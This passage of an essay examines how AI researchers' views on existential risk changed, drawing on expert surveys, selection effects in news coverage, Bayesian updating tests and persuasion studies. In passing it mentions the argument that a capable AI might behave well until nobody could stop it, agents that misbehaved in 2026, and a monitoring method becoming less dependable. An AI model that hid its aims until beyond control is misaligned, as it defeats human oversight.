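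The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is more useful because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and Hinton and Bengio went public with their alarm. Researchers brought their forecast of human-level AI forward by 13 years, but as a group they did not become more afraid of it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent. Answers to two more direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment hardly changed. Hinton and Bengio were therefore typical of their field that year in shortening their timelines, but not in their alarm. Bengio was one of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) thank him by name in the preprint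 of the same paper.

No survey in the series is recent enough to show how researchers reacted to the incidents of 2026. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that she had led a fourth survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't answer. Critics have said the survey overstates the danger, for instance in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and one obvious worry is that people frightened of AI were more likely to reply. Grace has good answers to this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent.

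Her answers support the median, but uneven reply rates can more easily distort a count of converts. Suppose 40 of 1,000 researchers have changed their minds, and 30 percent of converts reply to the survey, compared with 15 percent of the others. The survey would get replies from 12 converts and 144 others. Converts would make up nearly 8 percent of the replies, almost double their true share of 4 percent, while the median might not move at all.

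### When the average moves and nobody does

AI Impacts surveyed a new set of recent authors each time, so a change in its averages needn't mean that anyone changed their mind. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are concerned. If 400 more join over a few years and 240 of them are concerned, the share of concerned researchers rises from 30 to 39 percent even though no one has changed their mind.

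AI research has grown quickly, and half of the 2023 survey respondents had worked in their area for five years or less. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 58 percent of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 48 percent of those with 20 years or more in their field. As the most experienced researchers retire, the average could rise even if no one changes their mind. The 2023 survey also covered six publications and conferences instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that the new groups held similar opinions to the old ones.

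An average can stay steady even when many people change their minds. If 100 sceptics become concerned while 100 concerned researchers become sceptical, the average may not change.

Researchers can tell these cases apart only by surveying the same people again. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2019 by writing to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers. Separate groups surveyed in 2016 and 2019 had given nearly the same forecasts, with a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2058 and 2060. But the 49 people's forecast had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift could be chance. It also concerns timing, so it can't show whether anyone became more worried.

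AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes another attempt to contact the earlier respondents and compare their answers over time, but gives no results for it.

The best recent example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7 and the rise of humans ranks 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. About 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent (roughly 40 people) went up by more than one point, and 11 percent (roughly 29 people) went down by more than one point. The experts' mean rose by only 0.2 points, so the mean alone does not show these larger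 changes.

Impact is different from risk, since AI could transform society for the better. But in May and June 2026 the institute also asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate for this century as 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Asking the same people again would come close to counting who had changed their minds and who had not. The institute would also have to ask for their reasons, because an expert's estimate can change when only her view of timing has. If she shares both median estimates, treats those as the only two scenarios, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent, her overall estimate should rise from 3.6 to 6.8 percent.

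Following the same people over time doesn't help much if they chose to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard before and after it. On arrival, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023, so the audience had few sceptics who could change their minds.

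### Why reversals make the news

A resignation or recantation gives reporters an event, a date and usually a quotation, but they have nothing new to write about a sceptic who hasn't changed their mind. Jordan said of young employees who quit AI companies over the dangers of AI that "they know they're going to attract attention". Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies who rejects the extinction warnings, called Jacob Coxon the "media darling of the moment" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus also defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought the posts were informative about what people inside the companies believe.

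A news story about a sceptic who changed his mind is weaker evidence if the newspaper was watching several sceptics. If a reader had picked Walter in advance and then heard that he had become concerned, the ratio would be 8. If a newspaper instead watches ten sceptics like him and runs an article when any of them converts, the probability that at least one converts is 1 − 0.60¹⁰, or 99 percent, if the risk is serious, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, if it isn't. The ratio for "a sceptic has changed his mind" is then only about 2.5. The table extends this calculation to larger groups and to people like Ines who stop worrying.

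| What the reader hears | Person picked in advance | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sceptic has become concerned | 8 | 2.5 | 1.01 |
| A concerned person has become hopeful | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

With 100 people to choose from, the newspaper will almost certainly find someone who changed their mind, whatever the truth about AI, so the article should hardly change the reader's estimate. A reader who treats each such story as strong evidence will become more alarmed after one and less alarmed after the next. If she mostly reads people who share her opinions, she may see only the changes of mind that support them.

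An unchanged view does get attention when the person who holds it is famous and it contrasts sharply with others' views. Forlini opens the article about LeCun by pointing out that he is the only one of the three laureates who isn't deeply concerned. If Hinton and Bengio had also stayed calm, his lack of concern would have been much less newsworthy.

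## Whether changes of mind follow the quality of arguments

By the end of 2014, anyone could read the main arguments for AI risk. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, explained why a very capable system might seek power whatever its goal, and why it might behave well until nobody could stop it. Yet most of the deep-learning researchers who became concerned did so after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The arguments had barely changed in between. Researchers could have accepted good arguments much sooner, and it isn't obvious why a fluent chatbot should have made bad ones better.

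### How researchers met the arguments before ChatGPT

David Krueger, the student who told Bengio why he was worried, published a memoir in 2026 about more than 12 years of arguing over AI risk. In late 2012 he took an online course by Hinton and saw neural networks recognise images and invent plausible words. In one afternoon, he went from thinking that real AI was at least a century away to expecting it in a couple of decades. He joined the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning. He expected that the experts there either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing people, or hadn't thought about it, and he found that most hadn't thought about it.

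*Superintelligence* made them respond. By Krueger's account, Bengio blamed people's worry on too much science fiction, played down the danger on Radio Canada, and sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

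If Krueger remembers correctly, Bengio had rejected the arguments years before he read Russell's book in 2019, which is good evidence that he started on the other side. But the point about whales is a weak objection, since nobody had claimed that size alone makes a brain intelligent. Bengio seems to have argued against the idea without testing his own view very hard.

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Those who doubted the arguments often said that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their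 work, or that testing would catch the problems. Many of these researchers could raise an objection when asked, but had never had to defend it.

### Two explanations for the delay

One explanation is that ChatGPT gave researchers new evidence about how fast AI was advancing. Suppose that in 2014 a researcher put the chance of powerful AI by 2050 at 5 percent, and the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came at 20 percent. His estimate of a catastrophe by 2050 was then 1 percent. If ChatGPT persuaded him that the chance of powerful AI by 2050 was 60 percent, that estimate would rise to 12 percent, even though he thought powerful AI was no more dangerous than before.

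The other explanation is that researchers had neglected a sound argument until the danger felt close. Suppose a colleague had always given powerful AI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2050, but had put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived at less than 2 percent, because he had never thought about that question properly. In 2023 he did, and raised the second figure to 20 percent. His overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe also rose from 1 percent to 12 percent, but he had learned nothing new about AI.

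To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to ask each researcher who became alarmed how likely a catastrophe is if powerful AI arrives, and compare the answer with his earlier one. AI Impacts asked researchers across the field nearly the same question, and the typical answer didn't change between 2022 and 2023, even though they expected human-level AI much sooner. That result fits the speed explanation for the field as a whole, but it may not hold for the few who became alarmed.

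The speed of AI progress is a weaker explanation when someone changes their estimate of whether a catastrophe will ever happen. Joe Carlsmith discusses a related problem, predictable updating, in the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. Suppose a researcher in 2014 puts the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 1 percent. He also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he will one day talk to a fluent machine, and he knows that this would raise his estimate to 20 percent. Then his 2014 estimate should already be at least 10 percent, which is half of 20 percent. Many researchers expected fluent machines eventually, so if talking to one made them fear an eventual catastrophe, they had probably failed to think ahead.

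A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests another reason for the delay, which is that some researchers doubt abstract theoretical arguments can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. They would have set aside the arguments of 2014 until there were systems to test them on. This policy is reasonable, since many long theoretical arguments turn out to be wrong. We would expect people who follow it to be alarmed by experiments on how AI systems behave, but in 2023 Hinton and Bengio mostly pointed to how well the new models used language and reasoned. The explanation fits the philosopher Seth Lazar better, because he cited repeated evidence about control since GPT-4.

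Other people were waiting for institutions to react to AI. A former journalist criticised the movement's interest in AI after a conference in 2015, and eleven years later he wrote that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. People who reason this way can all wait for one another, then change their minds together when a few prominent scientists speak, so their agreement largely reflects the same evidence.

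Bengio's own account suggests that he changed his mind both because AI was progressing faster than he had expected and because he had earlier neglected the argument about control. He revised his timeline first, and only then took seriously an argument he already knew. His change of mind should therefore count for less than it would if he had considered the argument and rejected it for eight years.

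### Checks to apply to a convert

Four checks help to show whether someone changed their mind for good reasons.

The most useful test is whether the stated reason supports the conclusion. The former journalist passes because he limited his claim. AI had become as important as the people at the conference predicted, so he concluded that he should have taken them seriously and should trust their forecasts more in future. He added that his mistake was not a failure to adopt their exact view of the dangers. Someone who went from "AI improved quickly" to "AI will probably kill us" would have skipped the questions of what goals AI would have and whether people could contain it.

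It also matters whether the reason was new to the convert. If it wasn't, something else must explain the timing.

A convert should be able to state the other side's case in terms that side would accept. Former sceptics have an advantage, but people can misremember their old opinions as sillier than they were. Converts can check whether they have been fair by publishing their reasons and seeing what critics say. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* followed hundreds of responses to the blogger's explanation of why he was no longer a "doomer". He then changed his mind about one part of his argument and repeated another more firmly.

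Finally, a convert may have made predictions that have since come true or failed, and the reasoning behind them matters as well as the result. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes going to a dinner that OpenAI held about its early model GPT-2, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He was right that GPT-2 would do no damage. But he now says he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone and the people who worried about later models had the better argument.

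Hinton and Christiano have both made predictions that failed, in opposite directions. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train them. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

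The table applies the checks to three concerned researchers and to Matthew Barnett, who became more optimistic about alignment.

| | Does the reason bear on the conclusion? | Was it new to them? | Can they state the other side's case? | How have their predictions done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | On timing, yes; on goals, only slightly | Yes: GPT-4 and his own failed experiments | Partly: he allows for calmer colleagues' opinions but relies heavily on analogy | Too fast on radiology |
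| Bengio | On timing, yes; his view on control needs a separate argument | The timing evidence was, the control argument wasn't | Yes: he used to make it | Language arrived sooner than he expected; his 5–20 years is still open |
| Christiano | Yes, on both timing and goals | The incidents and the pace were, the theory wasn't | Yes: he argued with both more and less worried people | Too slow on mathematics |
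| Barnett | On the difficulty of alignment, yes; on permanent loss of control, only slightly | Yes: GPT-4's grasp of human values | Mostly: he accepts that his critics never doubted AI would understand values | Mixed: audits improved, but agents misbehaved in 2026 |

Christiano does best on the first check, although he was never a sceptic. Hinton and Barnett disagree with each other but share a weakness. Each has good evidence for one part of the question but gets attention mainly for his view of the whole. Somebody could pass all four checks and still be wrong, but a reader who knows how each person did on them can decide which part of her own estimate to change.

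### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a way to test people's reasoning without judging their evidence. A rational person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become more certain as she does so. If she changes her mind back and forth and ends up as unsure as she began, she was probably reacting to noise.

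A person's uncertainty about a claim can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the probability they give it. Uncertainty is highest at 50 percent and falls to zero at 0 or 100 percent. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In one example, a woman watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. She starts out thinking the chance is 25 percent, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. After the second toss it is zero.

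| Tosses | Her probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty she lost. She moves more than that in two of the outcomes and less in the other two, even though she reasons perfectly in all four.

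That is why one convert's history can't settle whether he is rational. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* updates an estimate of 3.38 percent that its writer made about a year earlier. The movement is only 0.02, but the writer's uncertainty rose from 0.03 to 0.14. People would clearly be reasoning badly if everyone's estimates behaved like this, but one person's change may just be what the evidence required.

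The same mathematics does limit how often such a shift should happen. A rational person's current estimate is the average of her possible future estimates, so someone at 3.38 percent has at most a 19 percent chance (3.38/17.42) of ever reaching 17.42 percent. By the same calculation, Walter's chance of going from 1 percent to 20 percent was at most 5 percent. Large moves away from either extreme should therefore be rare. David Dalrymple's fall from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent is much less surprising. Moves from the middle toward an extreme are fairly ordinary, and a rational person in his position could have had more than a 50 percent chance of making this one.

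If far more than 5 percent of sceptics who put the risk at 1 percent later raise their estimate to 20 percent, their original estimates may have been careless. They may also all have seen the same surprising AI model, in which case their changes of mind are closer to one rare event than to many.

Augenblick and Rabin's test can reject rational updating from one person's history of estimates only if that history is extreme. For someone who starts at 50 percent, rejection with 95 percent confidence requires movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) of more than 2.69, or about eight swings between 20 and 80 percent. Most converts have given two or three estimates in their lives, and many have given none.

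Vague estimates can also inflate measured movement. Christiano said he might waver between 33 and 66 percent, and each switch from one to the other would add 0.11 to his total. About 25 switches would put him over the limit even if he had learned nothing and his belief had stayed the same.

The test also doesn't work on Hinton's forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 100 percent, so the test can show that someone has changed their estimate too much. An expected number of years has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could be likely for some rational person.

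The test is much more useful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. Those who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable trait. But a thousand people revising one estimate of AI risk after the same news would provide a much weaker test than a thousand separate questions.

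Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A researcher who becomes slightly more worried with every new chatbot may therefore be giving each one too much weight, while a researcher who has seen strong evidence may have changed his mind too little.

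### What persuades people about AI risk

Five to six months after Vael Gates's interviews, 51 percent of the researchers who replied to a follow-up said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, nine of the 30 researchers who said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive went on to estimate when it might, so their views can't have been very firm. But the follow-up doesn't show which arguments persuaded people, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

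*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, used a stricter test. Some participants discussed an unrelated subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs, which showed how much people's answers change without any relevant argument. Others read one tailored message instead of having a conversation, which helped separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation.

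AI Impacts asked roughly 570 Americans to estimate the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one argument for AI risk and gave a second estimate. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main poll, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

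One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, so their opinion of an argument was a poor guide to its relevance. But it came third from last at raising their estimates, so they weren't responding entirely at random.

In an early version of the poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people then lowered their estimates, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised them. Lowering an estimate in this way can be reasonable, because someone who had assumed that the case for concern was overwhelming should become less worried on learning that it is only fairly good.

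The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although people often use it in public. A commenter noticed that it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5 percent, while the average respondent had started at 24 percent. Anyone who started above 5 percent could reasonably find the experts' figure reassuring.

Experts seem harder to persuade with a short text. Field gave each AI expert in his survey one of four readings that took less than five minutes. The readings included an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no statistically clear difference between the readings. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so he could have detected only a large effect.

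Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the familiar group included safety researchers. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a good introduction should reduce scepticism, though a five-minute one may be too short to test this.

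Researchers also have preferences about who is arguing. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* reports a pilot study in which 28 machine learning researchers preferred technical texts, usually by others in their field, to philosophical ones. They liked an essay by Jacob Steinhardt best. A commenter pointed out that it makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so it may have been popular partly because readers had to accept so little.

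The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 heard a much longer case. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with a physicist, Greg Kestin, for 35. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two men wrote together, compares the answers of 89 people before and after:

| How much they had already heard | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
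|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers should change their estimates more than experts, because the arguments are new to them. But both groups started with similar estimates, and the newcomers finished higher. If the newcomers had only learned what the experts already knew, they would have no obvious reason to end up more worried than the experts. They may have given a new argument too much weight, or the experts may have known more counterarguments. Only two experts changed their answers, so the experts' average is very weak evidence.

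Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, which compares a tendency to move upward with an even chance of moving either way. This is strong evidence that the event made people more worried, but it is not evidence about whether the added worry was justified.

Attendees gave their second answers immediately after the event, which may also exaggerate the change. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation with an AI model shifted people's political views by 0.36 standard deviations, about a third of the typical spread of opinion, while covert persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary AI use had little effect. The open conversation kept people on the subject, so the comparison doesn't prove that such changes fade, but it is a reason to ask converts again after a few months what they believe.

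Among the general public, people's politics can affect whether a warning persuades them. The market research firm Engagious told Americans to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. According to its *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Respondents supported the six policies in the survey whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

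*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised them most and those about existential risk least. This helps campaigners, but it isn't evidence that AI is more likely to take people's jobs than to kill them, because a threat to one's child is easier to imagine than extinction, regardless of which is more likely.

### Converts who did new work

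People often think a convert's arguments are stronger, as Lyons and colleagues found with Mark Lynas's talk about genetically modified crops. They don't seem to care much how the convert changed his mind. In the longest clip of the talk, Lynas explained that he had noticed a contradiction between his respect for climate science and his movement's rejection of science on crops, and had then read the research. People who watched this clip rated his arguments no higher than did people who heard only that he had changed his mind.

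Lyons and colleagues also asked viewers whether Lynas had gathered new information, thought carefully or been manipulated, but their answers didn't explain the effect of his conversion on their attitudes. The viewers gave him little extra credit for research, although a convert's research is one of the main things a careful reader should want to know about. Only 8 percent of participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, so experts might react differently.

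Scientific fields can change direction without anyone changing their mind. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with them published about 8 percent more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader who was still alive.

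The study measured publications, not beliefs, so it doesn't show that the leaders were stubborn or wrong. But it suggests that a new consensus can form more because new people enter a field than because those already in it are persuaded. That makes public reversals by the founders of deep learning unusual. The finding could also apply to AI safety, where a few early writers shaped the subject and newcomers with different views may have stayed away.

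The physicist Richard Muller is a better example of someone changing his mind because of evidence. He had doubts about the temperature records behind global warming, and in 2010 he helped set up the Berkeley Earth project to reanalyse them. Some of its funding came from a foundation associated with Charles Koch, whose company has large oil interests. Muller's team checked the sceptics' complaints that growing cities had warmed the thermometers, that badly placed stations had distorted the results, and that earlier researchers had chosen their stations selectively. The team found that none of these explained the warming.

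In 2011 Muller concluded that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of it had been right. A year later he announced that people had caused almost all of it, relying on how well carbon dioxide levels matched the temperature curve. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked with the project, thought that analysis was far too simple. Most climate scientists already accepted his second conclusion on other evidence, but Muller's work supported his first change of mind better than his second.

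Some critics doubted that he had ever been much of a sceptic. This hardly mattered, because he published the data and methods so that other people could check them. His scepticism was valuable mainly because it led him to run the tests that sceptics had asked for. Those tests didn't persuade all of them. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had long criticised the weather stations, had promised to accept whatever the project found, but he objected to its methods when the results came out.

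People who changed their minds about AI risk have less to measure, because there is no record of past superintelligences to reanalyse. Some have still done work that could have had the opposite result. Hinton's attempts at brainlike learning might have succeeded, and Jan Leike's audits might have shown newer models behaving worse. Jakub Pachocki reported that a monitoring method his company relied on was becoming less dependable. Readers can ask for the details of such work, and once they have them, it matters much less who did it or what that person used to think.

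Dalrymple's impression that models are better aligned than he expected, and Bengio's growing sense in early 2023 that ChatGPT was impressive, are harder for other people to check. Others could use the same models, but they couldn't inspect the expectations that the models had exceeded. A reader who relies on such an impression is trusting the person's judgement, so she has more reason to ask what he expected beforehand and whether he wrote it down.
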